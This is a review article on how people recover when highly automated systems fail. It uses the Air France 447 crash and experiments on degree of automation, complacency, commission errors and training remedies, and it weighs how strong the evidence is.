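# Interface and training measures that help people recover when highly automated systems fail

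## What a person must do when the automation fails

Automated systems do much of the work of flying aircraft and running power plants, and a growing share of driving, while a person supervises and stands ready to take over. Human factors researchers have long known that people who have been watching a process instead of controlling it tend to intervene more slowly or less well when the automation fails. They call this the out-of-the-loop problem. An automation failure here is any case in which the automation stops, misses something, gives wrong advice or acts wrongly, including when it is used outside the conditions it was designed for.

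### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at night at about 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators, gives the fullest account of what followed. At ten past two, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, the tubes that measure its airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

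The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aeroplane lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aeroplane was descending at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, and everyone on board died. The icing had corrupted the speed displays for about a minute at most, and the stall caused the invalid readings later in the descent. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that the initial problem was only a loss of airspeed information.

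### Four steps, and what weakens each

To recover from an automation failure, a person has to notice it, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known explanation of why each step suffers. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, usually including taking over in an emergency. An operator who takes over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has deprived them of practice and the fault has added to their work. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

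Bainbridge drew on industrial experience and other people's studies, and ran no experiment of her own to test the argument as a whole. Her paper has still had a lasting influence. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016. Strauch, a former employee of the US National Transportation Safety Board, also recalls that Bainbridge wrote when managers and regulators, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, were calling for human operators to be removed to eliminate human error.

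**Noticing.** A light and a loud alarm immediately alerted the crew of Air France 447 that the autopilot had disconnected. The false airspeed readings were much less conspicuous, and the pilots did not mention them for about ten seconds. Later, the stall warning competed with another alert that had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and the BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to identify the stall warning.

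When no alarm sounds, people notice a failure only if they are looking in the right place, and supervisors of automation look less. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Another cause is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the first experiment to demonstrate complacency, which Raja Parasuraman and others published in 1993. People without pilot training worked on a simple flight simulation. They detected over 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand, but substantially fewer when automation did the monitoring and they also had to steer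 and manage fuel. The drop disappeared when supervision was their only job. Because the participants dealt with a series of failures, the result concerns habits of checking and is weak evidence of how people respond to a first, unexpected failure.

When automation fails, a person must work out what is wrong. After the autopilot disconnected, the Airbus's message screen filled with consequences of the fault, including the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control mode. None of the messages showed that the airspeeds disagreed. The pilot who was not flying read them out in a disorganised way, and the BEA thinks the impression of many failures led the crew away from the simple cause.

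A diagnosis also depends on what the person already knew just before the failure. Researchers call this situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. They need this time to build up a set of predictions and decisions about the process, and someone who must suddenly take over from automation doesn't have it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) provided experimental evidence for this idea with a navigation task in which an expert system failed. They attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the shift from active to passive processing of information.

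**Choosing a response.** Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and both co-pilots had taken a simulator session on it within the previous six months, but neither called for it. The BEA examined earlier cases in which crews lost their speed indications in cruise, and none of those crews had applied the emergency manoeuvre either. The simulator scenario had no warning messages, but the real fault produced a stream of them, and the pilots apparently did not connect the two.

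Bainbridge's explanation for this kind of lapse is that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Operators also develop the working knowledge they need to respond to unusual events only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Automation that makes the decisions takes away both the practice and the feedback.

**Carrying it out.** The pilot flying moved his sidestick rapidly from one stop to the other to level the wings, and pulled the nose up at the same time. The BEA calls his nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive, and attributes them to startle, the lack of practical training in high-altitude flight and the unfamiliar control mode. Bainbridge described a similar pattern in process plants, where an experienced operator brings the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Experienced operators who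 go without practice can start to control the process like novices, because the ability to judge the size and timing of corrections is among the first parts of the skill to decline.

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill over a period without practice. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) cites Air France 447 as an example. The accident investigators' findings support a slightly different reading, because the co-pilots had never had in-flight training in handling the aeroplane manually at high altitude and so had little specific skill to lose. The difference matters for the remedy, since refresher practice is meant for people who have already been taught the skill.

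The steps also interfere with one another. On Air France 447, the crew tried to fly by hand before making any diagnosis. The BEA found that because they failed to steady the aeroplane, they could not understand the situation and so could not use the prepared procedure. Improving one step may therefore achieve nothing if the person is already stuck at another.

### Stages and degree of automation

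How much work the person must take over depends on how much the machine was doing. The usual way of describing this comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work into four stages: information acquisition (gathering data), information analysis (making sense of them), action selection (deciding what to do) and action implementation (doing it). A machine may take on any of these stages, and may do a little or nearly all of the work in each. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) combines stage and level into one quantity, the degree of automation, which rises when the machine covers later stages and when it acts with more autonomy within a stage.

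*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA (Wickens, 2021), uses the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At a low degree of automation, the aid displays all nearby aircraft, and the pilot judges which are dangerous and how to avoid them. A more autonomous design at the same stage displays only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat. An aid that also helps select actions may offer a choice, such as climbing or turning left. At a high degree, the pilot just hears a command to climb, and in some designs the machine also flies the manoeuvre. If a high-degree aid fails, the pilot has to assess the traffic and choose a manoeuvre without having done either beforehand, whereas a pilot with the low-degree aid has been doing both all along.

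Wickens's lumberjack analogy is that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The claim, known as the lumberjack effect, is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens adds that people do worst at the first failure after a run of correct operation, because they do not expect it at all. A test subject who has already met several failures in the same session has more reason to expect another, so studies that average over many failures can understate the problem.

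### Kinds of failure, and the errors that follow

Sometimes automation stops, and the person has to do the whole task by hand. Researchers measure how well the person does this as return-to-manual performance. A stop is often easy to notice, as it was when the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447.

Automation can also miss a problem and give no alert. A person who relies on the alert and so overlooks the problem makes an omission error. The Airbus's stall warning fell silent during the worst part of the stall, because the system discards its measurements of the wing's angle to the air when the measured speed drops below 60 knots. At least twice the pilot lowered the nose, the speed recovered enough for the warning to return, and he pulled the nose up again, which silenced it. A person who took silence to mean safety would have wrongly concluded that pulling up helped.

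Automation can also be wrong while looking the same as when it is right, and following its advice then is a commission error. The Airbus has a flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings became unreliable, then reappeared and at times indicated that the pilot should raise the nose further. The BEA thinks he probably tried to follow them, but it inferred this from how closely the aeroplane's pitch tracked the bars. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed is to switch the flight director off because its indications may be irrelevant.

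Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that imperfect decision aids lead to omission and commission errors in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people make commission errors. Some do not check the advice. Others check it, see that the evidence contradicts it, and trust the machine anyway. Others open the right readings but do not take in what they show. Making people check more will help with the first problem but may not help with the other two.

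### A laboratory test bed: AutoCAMS

To study these errors, experimenters need to know whether a person checked. Many of the relevant studies use AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a life-support system in a remote space capsule, and Manzey and colleagues describe its second version in detail. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Occasionally, one of nine faults occurs in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. A master alarm comes on, and the operator has to identify the cause and send the matching repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the order was wrong, the alarm light stays red and the manual work continues. Side tasks, such as writing down the carbon dioxide value every minute, compete for attention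 throughout.

An automated aid can help, and it comes in three versions. One names the fault and leaves the rest to the operator. Another also lists the actions to take. The most automated version carries out all the steps once the operator confirms its diagnosis and plan. Experimenters can also remove the aid to create a manual group for comparison.

AutoCAMS is useful because it hides most readings. To see one, the operator must click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which then opens for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four particular readings are enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis, so experimenters can compare the readings a participant opened with the ones they needed. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of this kind, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked it fully.

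Recording clicks shows which readings were on the screen, but not whether the participant understood them. Opening readings one by one also takes more effort than glancing across a real control panel, which probably discourages checking. Participants are seldom professionals. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, for example, tested 56 engineering students who had never used the simulation before.

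### Which remedy is for which step

An alarm cannot help a pilot who has noticed a fault but cannot diagnose it. Practice in hand-flying helps only after the pilot has noticed the fault. Bainbridge discussed early forms of most of the remedies that later researchers tested, and gave reasons to doubt them.

| Remedy | Recovery step it mainly serves | A doubt that Bainbridge raised in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
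| Leaving some decisions and manual work to the person | Working out what is wrong; choosing a response | Checking a computer's decisions while making one's own adds to the workload |
| Alerts and takeover requests | Noticing | Many flashing lights confuse, and someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails |
| Displays that show what the automation is doing | Working out what is wrong | Operators will not watch a display if failure is very unlikely |
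| Training with automation that fails | Noticing, through more checking; choosing a response | Artificially frequent failures make operators distrust the system |
| Practice of manual and diagnostic skills | Working out what is wrong; choosing a response; carrying it out | Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults |

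## How large the loss is and how well it is established

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended its conclusions in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, but conceded that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex real-world settings.

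### Eighteen experiments turned into rankings

A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, which express how far apart two groups are. The original papers rarely reported them, so the researchers used rankings instead. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with fully manual work at 0, and again by an outcome, such as how well people did the task by hand after the automation had stopped. Two conditions shared an outcome rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

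Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). The usual formula when there are ties is

τ = (C − D) / √(T₁ × T₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs left untied in the first and the second ranking. A value of +1 means that the outcome always improved as the degree of automation rose, and −1 that it always got worse. Suppose an experiment compares three aids. After a breakdown, people who had used the two simpler aids do equally well by hand, and those who had used the most automated one do worse. Of the three pairs, one is tied and two run in the opposite order, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2), or about −.82.

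The researchers averaged these values across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Outcome as degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average τ | Positive / near zero / negative | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 | below .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 | .03 |
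| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 | .056 |

More automation improved routine performance fairly consistently. It harmed return-to-manual performance and situation awareness less consistently, and the evidence for these harms is weaker than the summary figures suggest. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the researchers had stated their prediction beforehand, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values, to about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness.

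Tau also measures how consistently an outcome changes with the degree of automation, not how much it changes. An experiment in which people took two seconds longer to recover and one in which they lost control altogether can both score −1. The averages therefore support the claim that more automation tends to go with worse recovery, but they don't show how much worse. The method may also miss real effects, because it records a difference as a tie whenever an experiment was too small to make it significant.

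### The step from analysing to acting

The researchers also looked for a point at which the loss becomes much larger. Six of the experiments compared an aid that only helps to analyse information with one that also selects actions. Across these, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers concluded that people are much more vulnerable once the machine takes over some or all of the choice of action. They reasoned that choosing actions oneself maintains the awareness later needed for manual control. Where recovery is a serious concern, they advised keeping people at least partly involved in deciding and acting.

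The evidence for the figure of −.90 is weaker than it seems, because only two of the six experiments appear to have a return-to-manual result in the meta-analysis's table. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues has −.82, and one from the same Berlin laboratory on sleep-deprived people has −1. Their average is −.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Both experiments tested engineering students on AutoCAMS.

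Neither of them isolates the step from analysing to selecting. The sleep experiment compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also carried out the response, and had no aid in between. With two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1. Manzey and colleagues did include the intermediate aid, which recommended actions but left the operator to carry them out. People who had used it performed as well on returning to manual work as those who had only received a diagnosis. The loss appeared only with the aid that also carried out the actions. On this evidence, the critical boundary for return-to-manual performance could just as well be one stage later, between selecting an action and implementing it.

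Experiments in which the aid gave wrong advice support the original boundary better. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who tested pilots with two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. The pilots' decisions improved when the aids were right and got worse when the aids were wrong, and the aid that recommended a response did more harm when it was wrong. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in command-and-control decisions, where accuracy fell most when a wrong aid had named a single best option.

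The meta-analysis is less useful for judging remedies. None of the 18 experiments trained people with automation that failed, so the analysis could not test whether such training reduces the loss. The researchers detected no effect from clearer displays of what the automation was doing, but they were reluctant to conclude that displays do not help, because they had too few experiments to detect one. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. Three used experts in realistic simulations of flying, air traffic control and the control of unmanned aircraft, and their results did not differ noticeably from the rest.

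### Fifty-six students and a wrong diagnosis

One of these rankings comes from the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. They trained the 56 students for about half a day and, on a second day, assigned 14 to each of four groups. One group worked by hand, and the others each used one of the three AutoCAMS aids: diagnosis alone, diagnosis with recommendations, or the aid that also acted.

The test consisted of five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. In the next three, the aided groups had aids that diagnosed all 18 regular faults correctly. The experimenters had told these groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid's first failure came at the end of the fourth block, when it misdiagnosed an extra, seventh fault. In the fifth block, everyone worked by hand again.

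When the aids were right, all three raised the share of correct diagnoses from between 81% and 86% to nearly 100%. The manual group averaged 91% over the same blocks. The group with the most automated aid took 20.9 seconds on average to issue the correct repair order, compared with 28.3 seconds for the group given only a diagnosis and 28.5 seconds for the group also given recommendations. The most automated group also let the oxygen level stray outside its target range for less time, about 103 seconds compared with 143 and 138.

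Part of this speed came from less checking. All three aids supplied the same diagnosis, so Manzey and colleagues infer that users of the most automated one accepted it sooner. These users checked as thoroughly as the other groups when they only had to look at readings. But the most complex faults could only be confirmed by intervening in the system and watching the effect, and for these they tended to look at the readings and skip the intervention.

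The false diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 people who had an aid. It misled 43% of those given the diagnosis alone, 50% of those given recommendations and 36% of those whose aid also acted. In the manual group, who faced the same fault without a diagnosis, only 1 of 14 got it wrong. The fault was therefore easy enough for trained people to identify, and many of those with an aid missed it because the aid's diagnosis was wrong.

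These numbers don't support the idea that commission errors rise with the degree of automation, but they don't refute it either, because the number of people who made these errors differs by only one or two across the three groups. A result of 5 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

The checking records from this fault are also hard to explain if complacency just means failing to check. Eleven of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that people had looked at the readings without taking them in, and investigated this in a second experiment on how experience with an aid affects checking.

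The effect of taking the aids away was much weaker. In the fifth block the aided groups diagnosed as accurately as they had in the first, and faster, probably because they had practised. Only control of the oxygen level showed a loss. People who had used either of the two simpler aids controlled it considerably better than in the first block, and those who had used the most automated aid controlled it slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant (p < .05) after Manzey and colleagues combined the users of the two simpler aids into one group, and they called the indications weak. Most of the difference arose because users of the most automated aid did not improve with practice as the others did.

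### Wrong automation and absent automation

The experiment produced two very different results because the aid was first wrong and then unavailable. In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues make the same distinction between a support system that makes errors and one that suddenly becomes unavailable. The outcome depends on manual skill when automation is unavailable, but that skill doesn't help when automation is wrong until the person notices the problem.

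The meta-analysis based its figure of −.34 for return-to-manual performance only on cases of complete breakdown. It counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor situation awareness, so they contributed to the figure of −.29. The −.34 therefore does not measure the overall loss from automation failure, because it excludes cases in which the automation was wrong. Those cases produced by far the larger loss in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

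The Berlin sleep experiment suggests that the two losses can move in opposite directions, because tiredness can make people more cautious with automation but worse at working without it. Thirty-two engineering students worked with AutoCAMS once during the day and once in the early morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the aid that only diagnosed and half had the aid that also acted. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis in the second session. Seven of the 16 people who met this failure during the day followed the aid, compared with 1 of the 16 who met it at night. The tired participants had checked more carefully, opening 97% of the readings they needed, against 92% during the day. But when the aid was taken away, those who had relied on the aid that also acted had considerably more trouble working by hand at night than during the day. With 16 people in each group, this result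 needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

The daytime results of the two experiments agree well. Across both, 25 of 58 alert students (about 43%) followed the first wrong diagnosis from an aid that had been right until then. The evidence for this kind of loss is more direct than the meta-analysis's evidence on breakdowns, but it comes from engineering students using one simulation in one laboratory.

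Experiments with a planned return to manual work probably make recovery look easier than it is when automation fails unexpectedly. In their experiment, Manzey and colleagues removed the aids between blocks, after a short break, when no fault was in progress, so nobody had to discover during an emergency that the aid had stopped working. The crew of Air France 447 lost their autopilot without warning, at the same moment as the airspeed readings became unreliable.

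### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Students who have trained for a day may differ from professionals with years of experience. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether existing data on human performance were fit to support design decisions in complex work, and asked why design guidance seemed committed to a model of questionable predictive value.

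Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They found no effect of the degree of automation on workload or on performance after a failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

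Eight crews each worked through four scenarios, one at each of four degrees of automation. The automation was a computerised system that helped the crew test the plant's pressure relief valves. In every scenario, one of these valves stuck open, which stopped the automated procedure, and the crew had to shut off the line with another valve. The stuck valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and during the automatic reactor shutdown that followed.

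Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their first objection was that the lumberjack effect concerns people who lose their support system or get bad advice from it, whereas in this experiment the valve failed and the support system kept working. A more automated aid that still works might well help a crew manage a fault in the plant, so there was no reason to expect a loss.

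*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2024) uses three aviation safety events to challenge one definition of automation failure as too narrow. It argues that a definition that is too narrow or too broad limits what models of human performance can explain. Air France 447 also supports the argument for a wider definition. Its autopilot disconnected because ice had blocked the probes that fed it, so a narrow definition would hardly count the event as an autopilot failure. A critic who otherwise sided with Wickens and colleagues in 2024 accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many real failures.

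Counting the stuck valve as a failure only partly answers the objection. When the valve stops the procedure, the crew has to solve a problem in the plant, but the automation has not given them false information about it. The experiment therefore provides evidence about automation that reaches its limits, but little about whether crews would have caught wrong advice from the system.

The finding that most directly contradicts the lumberjack effect concerns situation awareness and depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight measurements of the plant had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and that the ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning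 answered that the meta-analysis had also used a broad definition of situation awareness measures, which included indirect signs such as errors. This is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but it does not make the questionnaire a better measure of what operators knew while the fault was developing.

When asked, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as the degree of automation rose. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews might have disliked a new system or been unfamiliar with it, and that the model doesn't predict opinions. Experienced operators may still see risks that four scenarios are too few to reveal. Their ratings are therefore a reason to look harder for the effect, but the ratings don't show that recovery became worse.

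With eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, may have been somewhat low. They reanalysed the results with data from two more scenarios and again found no effect of the degree of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the power of the larger analysis at .94, but power depends on the size of the effect one hopes to detect. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It could therefore test only the part of the lumberjack effect that concerns failure.

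The critics in 2024 also pointed to accidents. In one list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents related to automation, the crew had lost awareness or were out of the loop in 58% of cases, and most of those crews were presumably experienced. The list shows that professionals can have this problem, but not how often they do, because it leaves out flights on which the automation failed and the crew coped, and it does not compare higher and lower degrees of automation.

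The question is unresolved. The nuclear experiment is a good reason to doubt that every increase in automation makes recovery worse for trained crews, and the meta-analysis lacked the evidence to establish this. But with only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a loss that is small or depends heavily on surprise. One contributor to the debate recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data favour the absence of an effect, whereas a conventional test can only fail to detect an effect.

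### Each person has only one first failure

The debate is hard to resolve partly because a person can experience a first failure only once, and later failures mostly show how people behave when they are already wary. Even so, most automation experiments expose each participant to several failures, and only a handful have measured the response to a single one.

In the nuclear experiment, a valve stuck open in all four scenarios, so only the first could surprise a crew. The eight crews therefore provided eight first failures, about two for each degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reported that crews continued to differ widely in whether and when they found the solution. This suggests that the later scenarios were still difficult, even though the crews had good reason by then to expect a stuck valve.

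To compare designs on first failures, researchers need a separate group of people for each design, and each person contributes a single yes-or-no result. Suppose that 50% of people follow a wrong diagnosis with one aid, and an improved aid would reduce this to 30%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

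n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is .50, p₂ is .30 and p̄, their average, is .40. The two terms in the brackets come to 1.36 and 0.57, the square of their sum is about 3.72, and dividing by 0.04 gives 93 people in each group. Manzey and colleagues had 14 per group, and an experiment of that size would detect this difference less than one time in five. Each of their participants gave nine hours, so comparing just two aids in the same way would take 186 people and almost 1,700 hours.

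A larger difference can be detected with far fewer people. About 22 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference between the roughly 43% of students who followed a wrong aid and the 7% who misdiagnosed the same fault without one. Small experiments can therefore establish that a fallible aid misleads people, but they are usually too small to show which of two designs misleads them less. Even 22 per group is hard to reach with professional crews, because comparing two designs would take 44 crews who had never seen the automation fail in that way, and the nuclear experiment had eight.

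## Leaving some decisions and some manual work to the person

If people recover worse after a machine has done most of the work, designers can have the machine do less. One option is to always leave part of the job to the person, usually the choice of what to do. Another is adaptive automation, in which the machine hands tasks back to the person or takes them over, based on a schedule or the person's state. Both options give up some of the benefit of working automation, so they are worthwhile only if they clearly improve recovery.

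### Why choosing for oneself might help

People remember material better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. The 2014 meta-analysis used this effect to explain why recovery seemed to suffer most once the machine chose the actions. An operator who works out a response has to think about the state of the system and what will happen next, and still has that knowledge if the automation then fails. Operators can agree with a recommendation they read without doing any of this thinking.

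Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, use the term passive information processing for the role of a person who watches what a computer does and accepts or rejects it. The person still scans the displays but does not plan, decide or carry anything out, and recovery requires all three.

People can also learn about the state of a system by doing some of the work manually. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could. The pilot was not making the corrections and so did not notice the fault growing. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it just above the ocean.

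### Experiments with intermediate automation

In the 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, an expert system took over more or less of a navigation task and then failed. Poor situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. The 2014 meta-analysis gave the experiment a tau of −.84 for situation awareness and the same value for return-to-manual performance, where it was the second most negative of nine. With five conditions, tau takes this value if seven of the ten pairs got worse with more automation and the other three were ties (−7/√(10 × 7)). If so, three of the five designs tied with each other. The result supports the general link between more automation and worse recovery, but it helps little in choosing a level of automation. The participants also had no other task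 to attend to, unlike most people who supervise automation.

Kaber and Endsley then tested a finer scale. They divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels. The five below show how much the person's role can vary between the extremes. In all five except manual control, the person and the computer share the monitoring.

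| Level | Generating options | Selecting one | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students worked on a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

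Students processed the most boxes when they planned alone and the computer helped only to carry out the plan. They processed fewer boxes when they and the computer generated options together than when they planned alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected that the students were overloaded, which would be consistent with Bainbridge's 1983 argument. When the computer generated the options, performance did not differ significantly between the student and the computer making the selection. In this task, at least, leaving the final choice to the person did little harm to performance while the automation worked.

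To simulate failures, the experimenters handed the whole task to the student for one minute, three times at random moments. Only the first could have been a surprise. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment, which scored +.03 for return-to-manual performance and +.60 for situation awareness in the meta-analysis. So recovery showed no steady trend across the levels of automation, while awareness tended to rise with automation, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris found. Awareness possibly rose because the task was so fast that students had more time to look at the whole screen when the computer did some of the work.

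Military flying provides some evidence for leaving the last decision to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Manual control produced the largest tracking errors. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. Faster monitoring may help people notice a failure sooner, but the result doesn't show that they would recover from it better.

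### Is a medium level best?

Results like these led to the advice to choose an intermediate level of automation. The 2014 meta-analysis cast doubt on that advice because it found that larger gains in routine performance came with larger losses in recovery. It concluded that every degree of automation had drawbacks.

However, their method was not suited to finding an optimum, because tau detects only a steady rise or fall. If the middle of three levels of automation gives the best recovery and the two extremes do equally badly, one pair of levels agrees with the ranking by automation, one disagrees and one is tied. Tau is then 0, the same as if automation had no effect, so averaging these values would hide the advantage of a middle level.

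A better reason to doubt the advice to choose a medium level of automation is that the best level depends on what one measures. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) found that low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels gave higher situation awareness, but this did not bring better performance or lower workload. "Medium" is also too vague to guide a designer, since it covers both decision support, where people help think up the options, and the rigid system, where they only pick one.

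The stakes matter as well. Suppose that a higher degree of automation brings a gain b each time it works and an extra loss c each time it fails, and that it fails on a fraction p of occasions. On average it pays off only if

(1 − p) × b > p × c

If automation fails once in 1,000 uses, automating more of the task is better on average as long as the extra loss from a failure is less than 999 times the gain from each normal use. A few seconds saved on every fault can make up for an occasional slow repair, but not for an occasional crash. The right division of labour therefore depends on the task.

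### When the most automated aid left people better prepared

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found a result that runs against the idea of leaving more to the person. According to Manzey and colleagues, the study compared two aids in an earlier version of AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation. Both aids diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, but one also carried out those actions unless the operator vetoed them. After the automation failed completely, people who had used the more automated aid did better by hand.

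Operators with the more automated aid spent more time checking the diagnoses. That aid gave them a fixed interval in which to veto, and they may have used it to form their own view of the fault. Operators with the recommending aid had to carry out the actions themselves and worked under different time pressure. Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret because of this difference and because participants improved strongly with practice during the experiment.

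In their later experiment, the most automated aid had no such interval, so operators could confirm its plan as soon as they liked. Its users were the quickest to accept the diagnosis and the only ones whose manual control did not improve afterwards. Protected time for checking may therefore matter more than the degree of automation, but this is only a hypothesis because the two experiments differed in other ways. The 2014 meta-analysis also included two 2002 reports by Lorenz and colleagues, with scores for return-to-manual performance of −.33 and +.33, which cancel out.

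Time may help because people need it to absorb the information they check. In the later experiment, those who caught the wrong diagnosis had spent longer on each reading. An experiment that gave users of every aid the same pause would show whether the pause or the automation made the difference.

### Handing the task back at intervals

Adaptive automation is meant to take tasks away from people who are overloaded and give tasks back to people who have been watching for too long. Only giving tasks back directly addresses the out-of-the-loop problem, but much of the evidence is about relieving overload.

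Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) studied how handing a task back to people affects how well they detect later failures. Doing the task by hand for a while could help by reminding people what normal readings look like. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this experiment and six others as evidence that adaptive automation improves performance and situation awareness, reduces workload and maintains skills. Because it cites the seven studies as a group, it is weak support for any one of these benefits.

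The 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley is on that list, but it supports only part of the claim. Participants did the main task by hand, except when automation took it over for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. They also had to monitor a gauge. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants and five levels of automation. The share of time under automation had little effect on situation awareness or the main task. It mainly affected workload and gauge monitoring. Monitoring improved when automation ran for longer because people had less to do and so had more attention to spare. None of these results show how well people recover from a failure.

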